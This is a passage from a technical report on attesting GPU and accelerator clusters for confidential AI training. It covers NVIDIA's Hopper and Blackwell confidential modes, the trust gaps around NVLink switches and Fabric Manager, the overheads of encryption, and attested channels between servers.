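Timing the GPU from a distance is also difficult, because variations in network delay could easily exceed the 5 milliseconds of slack in this example. The party that measures the time therefore has to be close to the GPU, and SAGE uses an SGX enclave on the host. SAGE doesn't need a key in the GPU, but it still requires trust in the CPU. The enclave also needs a clock that the owner cannot slow down. An inspector could avoid the timing problem by recomputing part of the work on trusted hardware, but this would check the results and not the device.

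| Design | What vouches for the accelerator | What the verifier must trust on the host | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | A key in the GPU | A confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA's driver | Commercial product |
| ITX | A key in a separate chip on the board | Nothing | One real IPU on a development board |
| Graviton | A key in the GPU | An SGX enclave that issues the commands | Emulated on ordinary GPUs |
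| SAGE | A timed checksum | An SGX enclave that measures the time | Software on a real A100 |

### How common these designs are

*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, compares 51 designs for accelerator TEEs. It sorts them by whether the main control logic is on the CPU side, on the accelerator side or split between the two. TDX Connect and SEV-TIO are split designs. The survey places the H100, ITX, Graviton and SAGE on the accelerator side, which shows that the accelerator-side label does not determine whether a verifier has to trust the CPU.

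Of the 51 designs surveyed, 42 rely on a CPU TEE. The survey lists attestation hardware for only four of the other nine, including ITX and GuardAIn, which is for Huawei's Ascend processors.

| Mechanism | Where designers put it | Main gap in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The CPU's TEE, a trusted layer at hypervisor level, firmware, the link or the accelerator | Firmware controls are too coarse to do the job alone |
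| Memory encryption | The CPU, the accelerator or the link | 30 of the 51 designs are open to physical attack because some encryption is missing |
| Attestation | The CPU's root of trust, a software check, the accelerator's root of trust or separate hardware | 34 of the 44 accelerators in the designs have no attestation |

The last figure describes the devices that researchers used in their experiments, not those in today's data centers. NVIDIA products make up 18 of the 34, and several are old gaming graphics cards. Wang and colleagues also name Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA as the only vendors to have deployed complete attestation. This overstates Graphcore's progress, since their source is the ITX paper, which describes a non-production board and unfinished software.

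The survey gives a practical reason for removing the CPU from the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver has 1.4 million lines of code, and AMD's GPU driver has 5 million. In a design like NVIDIA's, the whole driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, although only 9,612 lines of NVIDIA's driver deal with confidential computing. An error elsewhere in the driver could expose the session keys. Wang and colleagues also recommend separating the accelerator's attestation from the CPU's, because a combined service such as Intel's receives the identity and configuration of every accelerator it checks.

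### Accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD

The survey cannot show what a verifier could learn from a cluster of Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium chips or AMD Instinct GPUs in late 2026. The two TPUs it lists without attestation are simulations of the first and third generations, and a simulation cannot show whether the real chip has a signing key. The two AMD GPUs it lists without attestation are Radeon graphics cards, not the Instinct line for data centers. The survey does not include Trainium. The answer for all three can come only from the vendors' own documentation.

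In reading such documentation, it is important to check what produces the signature. Three kinds of evidence could come from the same server:

- *A report from the host's CPU* covers the virtual machine and its software, so an SEV-SNP report from a server with Instinct GPUs would not show that the GPUs were genuine.
- *A statement from the cloud's controller* covers what the controller can observe or enforce. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, manages the servers in its cloud. A signature from such a controller could identify the machine image that started, but any claim about the accelerators would be the controller's and not the chips'.
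- *A report from the accelerator* can cover its identity and firmware, provided the chip or its board has a key of its own.

A security controller can be useful even when the accelerators have no keys. HETEE, one of the surveyed designs, puts ordinary GPUs in a tamper-resistant chassis with a controller that attests the system to remote users. A verifier then has to trust whoever built and sealed the chassis to have put genuine GPUs inside.

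A signature from the cloud provider's own controller may be good enough for a tenant, since it can at least guard against a dishonest administrator. It is much weaker evidence for an inspector who is checking the provider itself. Google and Amazon design and run their own accelerators, so even a report signed inside the chip would probably lead back to a root certificate that the company controls. The company could then certify a fake device. An inspector would need an outside party to hold the root key or audit how the company issues certificates.

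AMD sells its accelerators to other companies, so its signature would at least be independent of most cluster owners. Wang and colleagues report that AMD plans to build an open-source root of trust, such as Caliptra, into future GPUs. Outsiders could then read the design of the part that signs the reports, but they would still need to check that the manufactured chip matched it.

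## Does attestation cover the links between GPUs in one server or rack?

An accelerator's attestation report describes a single chip, but in the example cluster eight B200s share each copy of the model. Their partial results travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, and through NVSwitches, the chips that connect those links. The results bypass both the CPU's memory and PCI Express, so encryption on either one doesn't protect them.

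The links and switches together form the "fabric". Software called Fabric Manager configures the switches and can divide them into partitions, so that one tenant's GPUs can reach each other but not another tenant's.

A vendor that calls the fabric protected could mean any of three things:

- *Encrypted traffic.* Someone who taps the links sees only ciphertext.
- *Genuine switches.* NVIDIA made the switches, and they run firmware with the expected measurements.
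- *Correct routing.* The switches carry a tenant's data only between that tenant's GPUs.

Each can be true without the others. A genuine switch will deliver unencrypted data to a stranger's GPU if a dishonest operator has set its routing table that way. Encrypted data stays secret even when it crosses a counterfeit switch, as long as only the GPUs hold the keys.

### Three ways to assign the GPUs

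NVIDIA has three confidential modes, and they treat the fabric differently.

| Mode | Who can share the switches | NVLink traffic | Devices that supply evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU (Hopper and Blackwell) | Nobody, since tenants don't use them | None | CPU and GPU |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper only) | Nobody, since one tenant gets all eight GPUs and all four switches | Unencrypted | CPU, GPUs and switches |
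| Multi-GPU (Blackwell) | Several tenants, each with its own partition | Encrypted | CPU and GPUs, but apparently not switches |

In single-GPU mode, each confidential virtual machine gets one GPU and cannot use NVLink. Since driver 580, released in August 2025, an operator can run several of these virtual machines on one Hopper server, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, their GPUs cannot exchange data directly. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same attestation steps for Hopper and Blackwell. Because this mode doesn't use NVLink, attestation doesn't need to cover those links, but the mode is unsuitable for a model that needs at least seven B200s just to hold its training state.

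Protected PCIe puts eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches into one virtual machine. The mode encrypts PCI Express traffic but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. NVIDIA's announcement of the general release, which requires driver 570 or later, says the company removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Security instead depends on giving one tenant every GPU on the fabric, so that no other tenant's GPU can receive its data.

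This doesn't protect against someone who taps the links. When a customer raised the point on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, the reply confirmed that a physical attack could expose the data and called the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The reply added that a suitable analyser may be hard to get because NVLink is proprietary, that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles would hinder a technician with an hour alone in the server room more than they would hinder a cluster's owner, who has time to modify boards and no reason to report a disturbed signal.

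Blackwell GPUs have hardware for encrypting NVLink. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted links among up to eight GPUs, but NVIDIA's driver still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. Later drivers added multi-GPU support. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists support for up to eight GPUs on B200 and B300 servers.

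On four B200s with driver 595.71.05, Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 11 to 18 percent and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. All-reduce, the operation that adds up the GPUs' partial results, slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. That is a drop of 16 percent, although their table gives it as 10. One would expect a slowdown like this if the hardware encrypts the traffic, but a speed test can't show that all the traffic is encrypted.

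### What NVIDIA's verifier checks on Hopper

For Protected PCIe, NVIDIA supplies a tool that the tenant runs inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a guide to the tool, describes these steps:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is set up for confidential computing.
2. It collects a report from every GPU and has either a local verifier or NVIDIA's online service check them.
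3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for every switch.
4. If the switches pass, it checks the topology, meaning whether the devices are connected in the expected configuration.
5. It marks the GPUs as ready for work.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* includes sample output in which eight GPUs and four switches pass, each switch has its own identifier, and the topology check succeeds. A tenant on Hopper can therefore get evidence that the switches are genuine and some evidence about how they are connected. If the example cluster used Hopper GPUs, its 128 servers would add 512 switch reports to the 1,152 CPU and GPU reports. At least one cloud provider, Google Cloud, has an attestation interface with a data type for eight Hopper GPUs and four switches.

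A topology check can show that eight GPUs and four switches are connected, but the routing tables determine where each switch sends the data it receives. *Architecture* doesn't explain how the tool verifies the connections, and it mentions no check of the routing tables. Incorrect routing matters less with Protected PCIe than it otherwise might, because every GPU on the fabric belongs to the same tenant. A wrong route could break the computation, but it couldn't send data to another tenant's GPU.

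The tenant also seems to control the software that sets the routes. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* lists Fabric Manager and the switch driver among the tool's prerequisites, and the tool comes from a folder of guest software. If Fabric Manager runs in the guest, the CPU's evidence can cover it, as long as measured code checks Fabric Manager before it runs.

An inspector shouldn't accept the tool's final table of results as evidence, because the tool prints it inside the virtual machine, which the owner may control. The tool can also load its evidence from a file instead of collecting it from the devices. In the sample, the tool generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, so the inspector has chosen neither, and the nonces don't link the two sets of reports. The inspector would need the signed reports themselves, made in response to its own nonce, and would have to repeat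 the topology check on them. NVIDIA doesn't let users change the tool's acceptance rules, so the inspector would have to check the GPUs against a list of expected identities separately.

### The missing switch evidence on Blackwell

NVIDIA's documents on switch attestation refer to Hopper hardware. NVIDIA's *Attestation* requires an LS10 switch that supports Protected PCIe, a mode that exists only on Hopper. The independent evidence-collection library announced in *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* supports Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but the only switch it lists is the LS10. NVIDIA's 2026 blog post describes the evidence for a Blackwell workload as the GPU's report combined with the CPU's measurements. The sample token from Intel's joint service also has no results for switches.

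These omissions don't prove that Blackwell's switches can't produce a report. NVIDIA's *Attestation Examples* lists a separate example for several Blackwell GPUs, and a tenant should ask NVIDIA whether the evidence for that mode includes the switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) is the best independent account of what a Blackwell tenant can verify, and it does not include the switches.

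Yin and Wang work for Phala, a company that sells confidential computing for AI. They had temporary access to a server with eight B300 GPUs and tested it with Intel TDX, NVIDIA driver 595.58.03 and dstack, the software they use to launch confidential virtual machines. The eight GPUs share two NVSwitches, which the host reaches through network cards reserved for management.

Fabric Manager offered 15 partition definitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. A tenant therefore cannot have three GPUs or an arbitrary pair. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. Yin and Wang had more success with small partitions than with large ones.

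| Tenants on the server | What worked | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| One with two GPUs | Each GPU could access the other, at 510 gigabytes per second | All-reduce and similar group operations |
| Two with two GPUs each | Each tenant saw exactly its own two GPUs, with confidential mode on and a healthy fabric | Attempts to break the isolation |
| One with four GPUs | All four GPUs appeared fully linked and healthy | A CUDA program, group operations |
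| Two with four GPUs each | Both virtual machines started and their GPUs passed attestation | A CUDA program |
| One with eight GPUs | The expected links appeared | A CUDA program, direct transfers, group operations |

The speed of 510 gigabytes per second is over 40 times what Yin and Wang measured between the virtual machine and a GPU. With NVLink disabled, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to a network path at about 10 megabytes per second. At that rate, sending the 140 gigabytes of gradients in the example once would take nearly four hours. A confidential tenant training a large model has no practical alternative to NVLink, so it also depends on whoever controls the switches.

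The isolation results are encouraging, but they show only what two well-behaved tenants could see on an honestly configured server. Yin and Wang did not test a tenant trying to reach its neighbour's GPUs or an operator changing the routes. Their main figures also come from single runs, and they have since returned the server. They did not measure how much encryption slowed NVLink on the B300, so their study doesn't check Asad and Grunseid's figures for the B200.

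According to Yin and Wang, a tenant on this server can verify its CPU quote, the GPUs' reports and settings, and the health and layout of the fabric as they appear inside the virtual machine. The tenant cannot verify which Fabric Manager program the host is running, how the operator has configured it, or what routing tables it has loaded into the switches. They conclude that the tenant still has to trust the operator's control software.

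The server's arrangement partly explains this. Under Protected PCIe, the virtual machine has the switches and can request reports from them. On the B300 server, the host kept the management network cards, and neither tenant could see them. A tenant in a shared partition probably shouldn't be able to configure the switches, because its neighbour also depends on them, but it could safely receive a signed copy of its own routes.

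Asad and Grunseid appear to disagree. They write that a remote party "verifies the whole arrangement through attestation", and they include the encrypted NVLink fabric in that arrangement. But they list only a TDX quote and a GPU report as evidence, and neither identifies the switches' configuration or a Fabric Manager running on the host. Their sentence is background to a performance study, whereas Yin and Wang looked at what the tenant could inspect.

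Both companies gain if customers believe that confidential GPUs are secure and fast. Phala's interest is a reason for caution about the successful tests, especially since others can no longer use the server to repeat them. The gap in the evidence is a more credible finding because it is unwelcome to a company in this business.

### Where Fabric Manager runs

The gap depends partly on where the operator installs Fabric Manager. According to a setup guide from Targon, a computing provider, Blackwell's multi-GPU mode needs Fabric Manager, which can run on the host, in a separate maintenance virtual machine, or in the guest. The guide's instructions put it on the host, which suits an operator with several tenants but gives each tenant the least evidence.

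In the example cluster, each server runs one virtual machine with all eight GPUs, so there is no other virtual machine on the server to protect. The owner could run Fabric Manager in the guest, where measured code could check the program before it starts. The verifier could then identify which program had set up the routes, but would still need evidence that nothing on the host could change them afterwards, for instance through the management network cards.

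For shared servers, Yin and Wang propose moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can produce its own attestation reports, and having the routing state signed. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide already describes a "service VM", a privileged virtual machine that runs the switch software. To be attestable, the service VM would have to be confidential, and the tenant would need a reference value for its contents.

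Fabric Manager can take instructions from other software. Kubernetes' *Fabric Manager partitioning*, for example, describes a driver that lets Kubernetes, a widely used system for scheduling programs on clusters, activate and deactivate partitions as it assigns work. A genuine Fabric Manager would carry out a malicious scheduler's request, so a hash of the Fabric Manager program is not enough. The tenant also needs evidence of the partition that the program actually set up.

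### What a dishonest Fabric Manager could do

Suppose a hospital group and a competitor each rent four GPUs on the same server, and the operator has replaced Fabric Manager with a version that helps the competitor. The table compares what this version could do when the links are unencrypted and when they are encrypted. The entries follow from how switches generally work, not from demonstrated attacks.

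| Action | Unencrypted links | Encrypted links |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to activate the partition, or drop its traffic | The run stops | The run stops |
| Record when and how much data crosses each link | Patterns visible | Patterns visible |
| Send a copy of the data to one of the competitor's GPUs | The competitor can read it | The competitor gets ciphertext |
| Deliver altered data to the hospital's GPUs | The training results could change | The GPUs should reject it, if the encryption also detects changes |

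NVIDIA doesn't support the unencrypted case with two tenants, for the reason shown in the table. Protected PCIe requires one tenant to have all eight GPUs so that no competitor's GPU can receive the copy.

NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service, which can happen even by accident. For example, Yin and Wang could not test a program on all eight B300s because the host's Fabric Manager had outdated partition data.

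Traffic patterns can reveal something about a model even when nobody can read the data. One common method of splitting a model across GPUs performs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If the example model has 80 layers, each training step produces 320 bursts of traffic. An observer could work out the number of layers from the number of bursts, the speed of the run from the length of the steps, and something about the batch from the size of the bursts. This is a minor leak for most tenants but could matter to a developer who wants to keep a model's design secret.

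Protection against data being copied or altered depends on details that NVIDIA's white paper omits. For PCI Express, Nertney and Mandakolathur name the cipher and explain how it detects altered and repeated messages. For NVLink on Blackwell, they say only that the path is encrypted, not how the GPUs agree on keys, whether the switches hold any keys, or how a GPU detects repeated messages. If the switches decrypted and re-encrypted all traffic, a counterfeit switch could read it, and the lack of a switch report would be much more serious.

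Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks multicast, which suggests that only the GPUs hold the keys. With multicast, which NVSwitches normally offer, a GPU sends data once and the switch delivers it to several others. This couldn't work if each pair of GPUs had its own key, because the receivers couldn't all decrypt the same ciphertext. But NVIDIA's notes for driver 580 also list the main multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe, which doesn't encrypt NVLink, so there may be another reason for the restriction.

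Unlike the hospital group, an inspector cares more about integrity than secrecy. A cluster owner who controls Fabric Manager might want to alter the computation or misstate which GPUs worked together. The risk of misstatement is limited on an eight-GPU server, because the fabric reaches only the eight GPUs that the inspector already knows about, but it is more serious on larger fabrics.

### Rack-scale systems

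In NVIDIA's NVL72 systems, NVLink joins 72 GPUs across a whole rack. The switches sit in separate trays and run their own Linux-based operating system, according to NVIDIA's networking documentation. To cover the whole rack, a verifier would therefore also have to check the switches, including their firmware and operating systems.

NVIDIA documents confidential-mode support for Blackwell only up to eight GPUs. Its 2026 blog post names the B200 and B300 servers but no 72-GPU rack. The Blackwell racks also use NVIDIA's own Grace CPU, whereas as of August 2025 the confidential mode for Hopper and Blackwell required an Intel or AMD processor with TDX or SEV. Even if each GPU in a rack could run confidentially in a different server, that doesn't mean the rack can run as one confidential system.

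A rack's configuration can also change during a run. According to NVIDIA's notes for a release of driver 580, the fabric keeps working at reduced bandwidth if one switch tray fails or someone removes it. An operator might therefore replace a tray without stopping a long training run, and evidence collected from the switches at the start would not describe the replacement. By default, a GPU must reset when it moves to another partition, and it would then need fresh attestation.

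NVIDIA promises to cover the whole rack in its next generation, Vera Rubin. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that the company announced the feature at the CES trade show, with systems due from its partners in the second half of the year. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Each rack combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, which NVIDIA also designs. In today's servers, evidence about the host CPU comes from Intel or AMD. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA supplies the CPUs, GPUs and switches, so the evidence for all three would presumably trace back to NVIDIA.

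The public record is less clear about what customers can use now. In May, Red Hat (2026) described NVIDIA's confidential computing as available on Hopper and Blackwell, and on Rubin "in the future", but NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* already lists Rubin among the supported platforms. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) says that Vera Rubin began shipping in August. That doesn't show that its confidential mode is ready. When NVIDIA's white paper described encrypted NVLink on Blackwell, the driver released that month still didn't support it. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public example of a customer attesting a complete rack, including reports from the switches and evidence of the routing.

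The partitions of such a rack could matter to an inspector as much as the chips. Suppose the owner declares a training run on 36 GPUs and says the other 36 are answering customers' questions. Signed reports from all 72 GPUs could confirm their identity and firmware, but wouldn't show whether the two groups could exchange data. The inspector would need evidence of the partitions from the switches, or from a Fabric Manager that the owner could not alter.

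## Does attestation cover the network, storage and management systems between servers?

NVLink encryption protects traffic only inside one server or rack. At every training step, each of the example cluster's 128 servers also sends about 280 gigabytes of gradients to the others through network cards and switches that the operator controls. Attestation can't verify these devices, or the storage, the scheduler and the management controllers, but the attested software in each server's virtual machine can limit what they can do.

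### A gradient's path between two servers

Suppose a GPU in server 1 has computed its gradients and has to send them to server 2. With bounce buffers, the transfer works as follows.

1. The gradients start in the GPU's memory, unencrypted but behind the GPU's firewall.
2. One of the GPU's copy engines encrypts them under a key that it shares with the virtual machine, and writes the ciphertext to a bounce buffer in main memory.
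3. The virtual machine copies the ciphertext into its private memory and decrypts it there.
4. The virtual machine places the gradients in a second shared buffer, where the network card can collect them.
5. The card sends them through the switches to server 2, which repeats the steps in reverse.

The GPU's confidential mode has no effect on step 4. The virtual machine has to encrypt the gradients again, under a key it shares with server 2. If its software doesn't do this, the operator can read the gradients.

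| Place | If the virtual machine encrypts network traffic | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind the firewall | Plaintext behind the firewall |
| Bounce buffer | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Virtual machine's private memory | Plaintext to its own software, ciphertext on the memory chips | The same |
| Shared buffer for the network card | Ciphertext | Plaintext |
| Network cards, cables and switches | Ciphertext | Plaintext |

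A cluster could therefore produce 1,152 valid CPU and GPU reports while sending every gradient across the network in plaintext. To rule this out, a verifier needs to know that the measured software encrypts its traffic.

Encrypting gradients sent between GPUs on different servers takes six cryptographic operations per transfer. The sending GPU encrypts the gradients, its CPU decrypts and re-encrypts them, the receiving CPU does the same, and the receiving GPU decrypts them. The CPUs therefore perform four of the six operations, although they hardly handle gradients in ordinary training.

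### Direct transfers from GPU to network card

Ordinary clusters avoid the CPU by using GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access), an NVIDIA feature that lets a network card read and write GPU memory over PCI Express. The gradients then go from the GPU to the card without passing through main memory.

This conflicts with the GPU's protection. The firewall blocks all outside access to protected memory over PCI Express, and an exception for the network card would expose plaintext gradients to a device that the host chooses and configures. The card could instead collect ciphertext from the unprotected part of GPU memory, but the GPU receiving it in another server couldn't decrypt it, because each GPU shares its session keys only with its own virtual machine.

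An October operations guide from NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA among the features that its confidential-computing products do not support. The guide's detailed tables cover the single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe, but not the multi-GPU mode for Blackwell that later drivers added. As of October 2026, no public document appears to name a confidential configuration that supports GPUDirect RDMA on Blackwell or Vera Rubin. The lack of such a document is weaker evidence than a statement from NVIDIA that no such configuration exists, but a tenant planning a cluster should assume that gradients will pass through the CPU.

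There are two plausible ways around the conflict. GPUs in different servers could agree on keys, so that the network card handled only ciphertext. Alternatively, the virtual machine could check the card's identity and firmware, then admit it to the trusted computing base through TDISP. The card would then receive plaintext and have to encrypt it before sending. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCI Express switch between a CPU and a GPU must also be able to pass encrypted link traffic through, so a server's switches may rule out the second approach.

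### The speed of the path through the CPU

Yin and Wang measured transfer speeds between a confidential virtual machine and one B300 GPU. Transfers into the GPU fell from 55.5 gigabytes per second in normal mode to 11.3 in confidential mode, and transfers out fell from 57.4 to 12.1. An H200, from the older Hopper generation, dropped to about 10 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the newer GPU was only slightly faster in confidential mode.

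For example, the training state of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. That fits on one B200, so each of the cluster's 1,024 GPUs can hold a full copy. The gradients take 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

In a ring all-reduce, the GPUs form a circle and divide the gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs. They pass the pieces around once to add them up and once more to distribute the sums. With N GPUs, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, or about 28 gigabytes here. If the ring visits each server's eight GPUs in turn, one link in eight runs between servers, and the ring can run no faster than those links.

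The cluster can also first add up the gradients inside each server over NVLink. Each GPU then holds the server's total for one eighth of the gradients, or 1.75 gigabytes. Eight rings, each with one GPU per server, combine these totals, and the GPUs then share the results over NVLink. The same 28 gigabytes leave each server, but spread over eight GPUs.

| Method | Data per GPU crossing to the CPU | At 55.5 GB/s | At 11.3 GB/s |
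|---|---|---|---|
| One ring over 1,024 GPUs | 28 GB | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Adding up inside each server first | 3.5 GB | 0.06 s | 0.31 s |

These times assume that a B200 behaves like the B300 that Yin and Wang tested, that sending and receiving happen at the same time, and that the network keeps up. They leave out the time spent on NVLink, the time spent encrypting network traffic and the fixed time needed to start each transfer. They also assume that all eight GPUs can transfer at full speed together. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because it requires the CPU to handle about 90 gigabytes per second in each direction, which Yin and Wang did not test. If the whole server managed only 34 gigabytes per second, the second method would take 0.8 seconds.

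Adding up inside the server doesn't help the 70-billion-parameter model, because its eight GPUs hold different parts of one copy. Each GPU has to send about 35 gigabytes, which takes 0.6 seconds at the normal rate and 3.1 seconds in confidential mode. If a step needed ten seconds of computation and the transfers didn't overlap with it, the step would take 13.1 seconds in confidential mode instead of 10.6.

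Training software normally hides such delays by sending the first gradients while the GPU is still computing the rest. This is harder in confidential mode, where Yin and Wang found that a copy requested in the background still blocks the part of the program that requested it. Copies within one CUDA context, a program's working session on the GPU, also queue behind one another. Using several processes, each with its own context, raised the rate to 34–40 gigabytes per second. Better software could therefore recover much of the loss, although NVIDIA limits the number of contexts because the GPU has a fixed number of secure copy channels.

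### Lee et al. on encrypted data-parallel training

The number of messages can matter more than their total size. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this for training in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and encrypts what it sends to other GPUs.

NVIDIA had not released drivers that would let several GPUs train this way in one confidential virtual machine, so the team, at the University of Southern California, wrote its own encryption routines to run on the GPUs' ordinary cores. To check the routines, the team compared single-GPU training times with those of a real H100 in confidential mode. The times differed by up to 16 percent for two image classifiers and by an average of 1.3 percent for language models.

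The six models trained were ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 for images, and two sizes each of BERT and GPT-2 for language. On four GPUs, encryption made a training step 8.7 times as long on average. ResNet-50 slowed the least, taking 3.3 times as long, while GPT-2 XL took 41.6 times as long. On eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times and the figure for GPT-2 XL rose to 81.8 times.

Lee and colleagues trace the slowdown to the number of cryptographic operations. An all-reduce among n GPUs has 2(n − 1) steps, and at each step a GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another, for a total of 4(n − 1) operations. PyTorch, the training software they used, collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever one is full. GPT-2 XL filled 142 buckets per training step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations, against 60 for ResNet-50.

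Larger buckets reduce the number of operations. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on two GPUs. The last column gives the number of transfers multiplied by the overhead of each.

| Bucket setting | Transfers per step | Relative cost of each | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 100 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 200 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 400 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 800 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

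At 400 megabytes, the cost of encryption fell by 90 percent. Training on four GPUs still took three times as long as without protection.

The largest slowdowns partly reflect the test conditions. GPT-2 XL left so little free memory that each GPU could process only one example per step, and with so little computation, any communication overhead was large by comparison. Fully sharded training, which divides the model among the GPUs instead of copying it to each one, slowed by only 21 percent on two GPUs.

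The result inside a server is different on later hardware. Blackwell's NVLink encryption runs at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. This is consistent with the 10 to 13 percent slowdown Asad and Grunseid measured on eight B200s. Lee and colleagues' 16-fold average is therefore a poor predictor of a B200 server's performance.

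The problem remains between servers. Lee and colleagues did not measure this case, but they predicted that encryption on the CPU would become the main bottleneck. Yin and Wang's tests suggest a somewhat different cause. Switching off the CPU's basic encryption instructions cut two-way bandwidth from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second, but switching off only the fastest versions of those instructions reduced it by just 3.4 percent. They conclude that bandwidth is limited by the copy channels and the time needed to set up each transfer, which they put at about 330 microseconds for a copy into the GPU.

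That delay makes Lee and colleagues' advice about buckets relevant to large clusters. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model used 44-megabyte buckets, about the default size, and added up gradients inside each server first. Each GPU would then receive around 80,000 small pieces per step from other servers. If the software copied each piece separately, the set-up alone would take 27 seconds. Even at 40 microseconds per copy, Yin and Wang's figure for the smallest copies out of the GPU, it would take three seconds.

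### Attested channels

Servers need to verify their peers as well as encrypt the traffic between them. An attested channel ties the encryption key to an attestation report, so that each server accepts only peers whose reports have passed. C8s, the design by Asad and colleagues, does this for Kubernetes clusters. A central program, the Certificate Distribution Service, checks the reports and issues certificates. If a tenant used C8s on the example cluster, with one virtual machine per server, it would work as follows.

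1. *Start.* The tenant launches the certificate service in a confidential virtual machine and checks its report by hand. It then gives the service a signed list of permitted measurements.
2. *Report.* The virtual machine on server 2 generates a key pair and sends the service a fresh report tied to the public key, along with evidence from its GPUs.
3. *Certificate.* If the report passes, the service issues a certificate for that public key.
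4. *Connection.* When servers 1 and 2 connect, each presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. They agree on fresh keys for the session and encrypt everything they send.
5. *Renewal.* The certificate expires within hours. To get another, the virtual machine has to pass attestation again.

The servers don't have to check each other's reports, which would be slow because the security hardware can sign only a limited number. If the tenant withdraws a measurement or raises the minimum patch level, an affected server stays in the cluster until its certificate expires, because C8s has no other way to revoke certificates.

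Renewal doesn't detect every compromise. The launch measurement doesn't change after launch, so a virtual machine that an attacker altered while it was running can still pass. A stolen private key also works until the certificate expires.

An attacker who obtained the certificate service's signing key could certify their own machine, add it to the ring, and read or change the gradients that passed through it. They couldn't decrypt traffic recorded earlier, because the session keys never reach the service. An outage of the service does less harm, since existing certificates keep working until they expire, but one longer than their lifetime would stop a month-long run.

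C8s may also fail to protect the most important training traffic. Asad and colleagues describe redirecting each program's TCP traffic through the encrypted channels, but RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system's TCP software, so this redirection wouldn't catch it. A program could copy gradients into shared main memory for the network card to send from there. To prevent this, the tenant would have to disable RDMA in the measured software or encrypt the gradients before the card reads them.

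*C8s* is a vendor's account of its own design and includes no attack tests or speed measurements for the encrypted channels. It's also inconsistent about where encryption ends when several programs share a virtual machine. One passage says every connection stays encrypted up to the individual program, but the conclusion says encryption currently ends at the server. This makes little difference in the example cluster, because each virtual machine runs one job for one tenant.

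Anyone can ask the certificate service for its current and previous lists of permitted measurements, so outsiders can see what the service enforces without relying on the tenant's word. But a list is no longer available after two further updates. Asad and colleagues leave the creation of a permanent public log to future work.

### What the network still reveals

Encryption hides what the servers send but not when they send it, how much, or to whom. Asad and colleagues acknowledge this limit for customers who connect to a service, and suggest a relay that hides the customers' addresses. The relay doesn't hide the traffic between the servers.

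Training traffic is unusually regular. In the example, an operator would see every server send about 280 gigabytes, pause, and send the same amount again. From this it could work out several things:

- *The size of the model.* A ring all-reduce sends each two-byte gradient nearly twice, so dividing 280 gigabytes by four bytes gives about 70 billion parameters.
- *The length of the run.* Each burst marks one training step, so counting the bursts gives the number of steps.
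- *The members of the job.* The addresses show which servers exchange gradients, and therefore how many GPUs work together.

The operator would need to guess the training method and the number format, but both are fairly standard. A tenant could disguise the pattern with dummy traffic, but this would use bandwidth that confidential mode already makes scarce. An inspector might be able to use the same pattern to learn the scale of a run without exposing the weights.

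### Storage, scheduler, management controller and clock

The network, storage and management systems can each stop a job, and no attestation scheme prevents that. Whether they can do more harm than that depends on checks inside the confidential virtual machines.

| System | What it can always do | What it could also do without a safeguard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Delete or withhold files | Read or change data, return an old checkpoint | Authenticated encryption and a separate record of the latest checkpoint |
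| Scheduler | Refuse to start a job, or end it | Start a different program or change its settings | Checks on both the program and its settings |
| Management controller | Cut the power or reset the server | Install old firmware, turn off confidential mode | A new attestation before releasing any key |
| Clock | Make valid certificates look expired | Make expired certificates look valid | A trusted source of time, or nonces |

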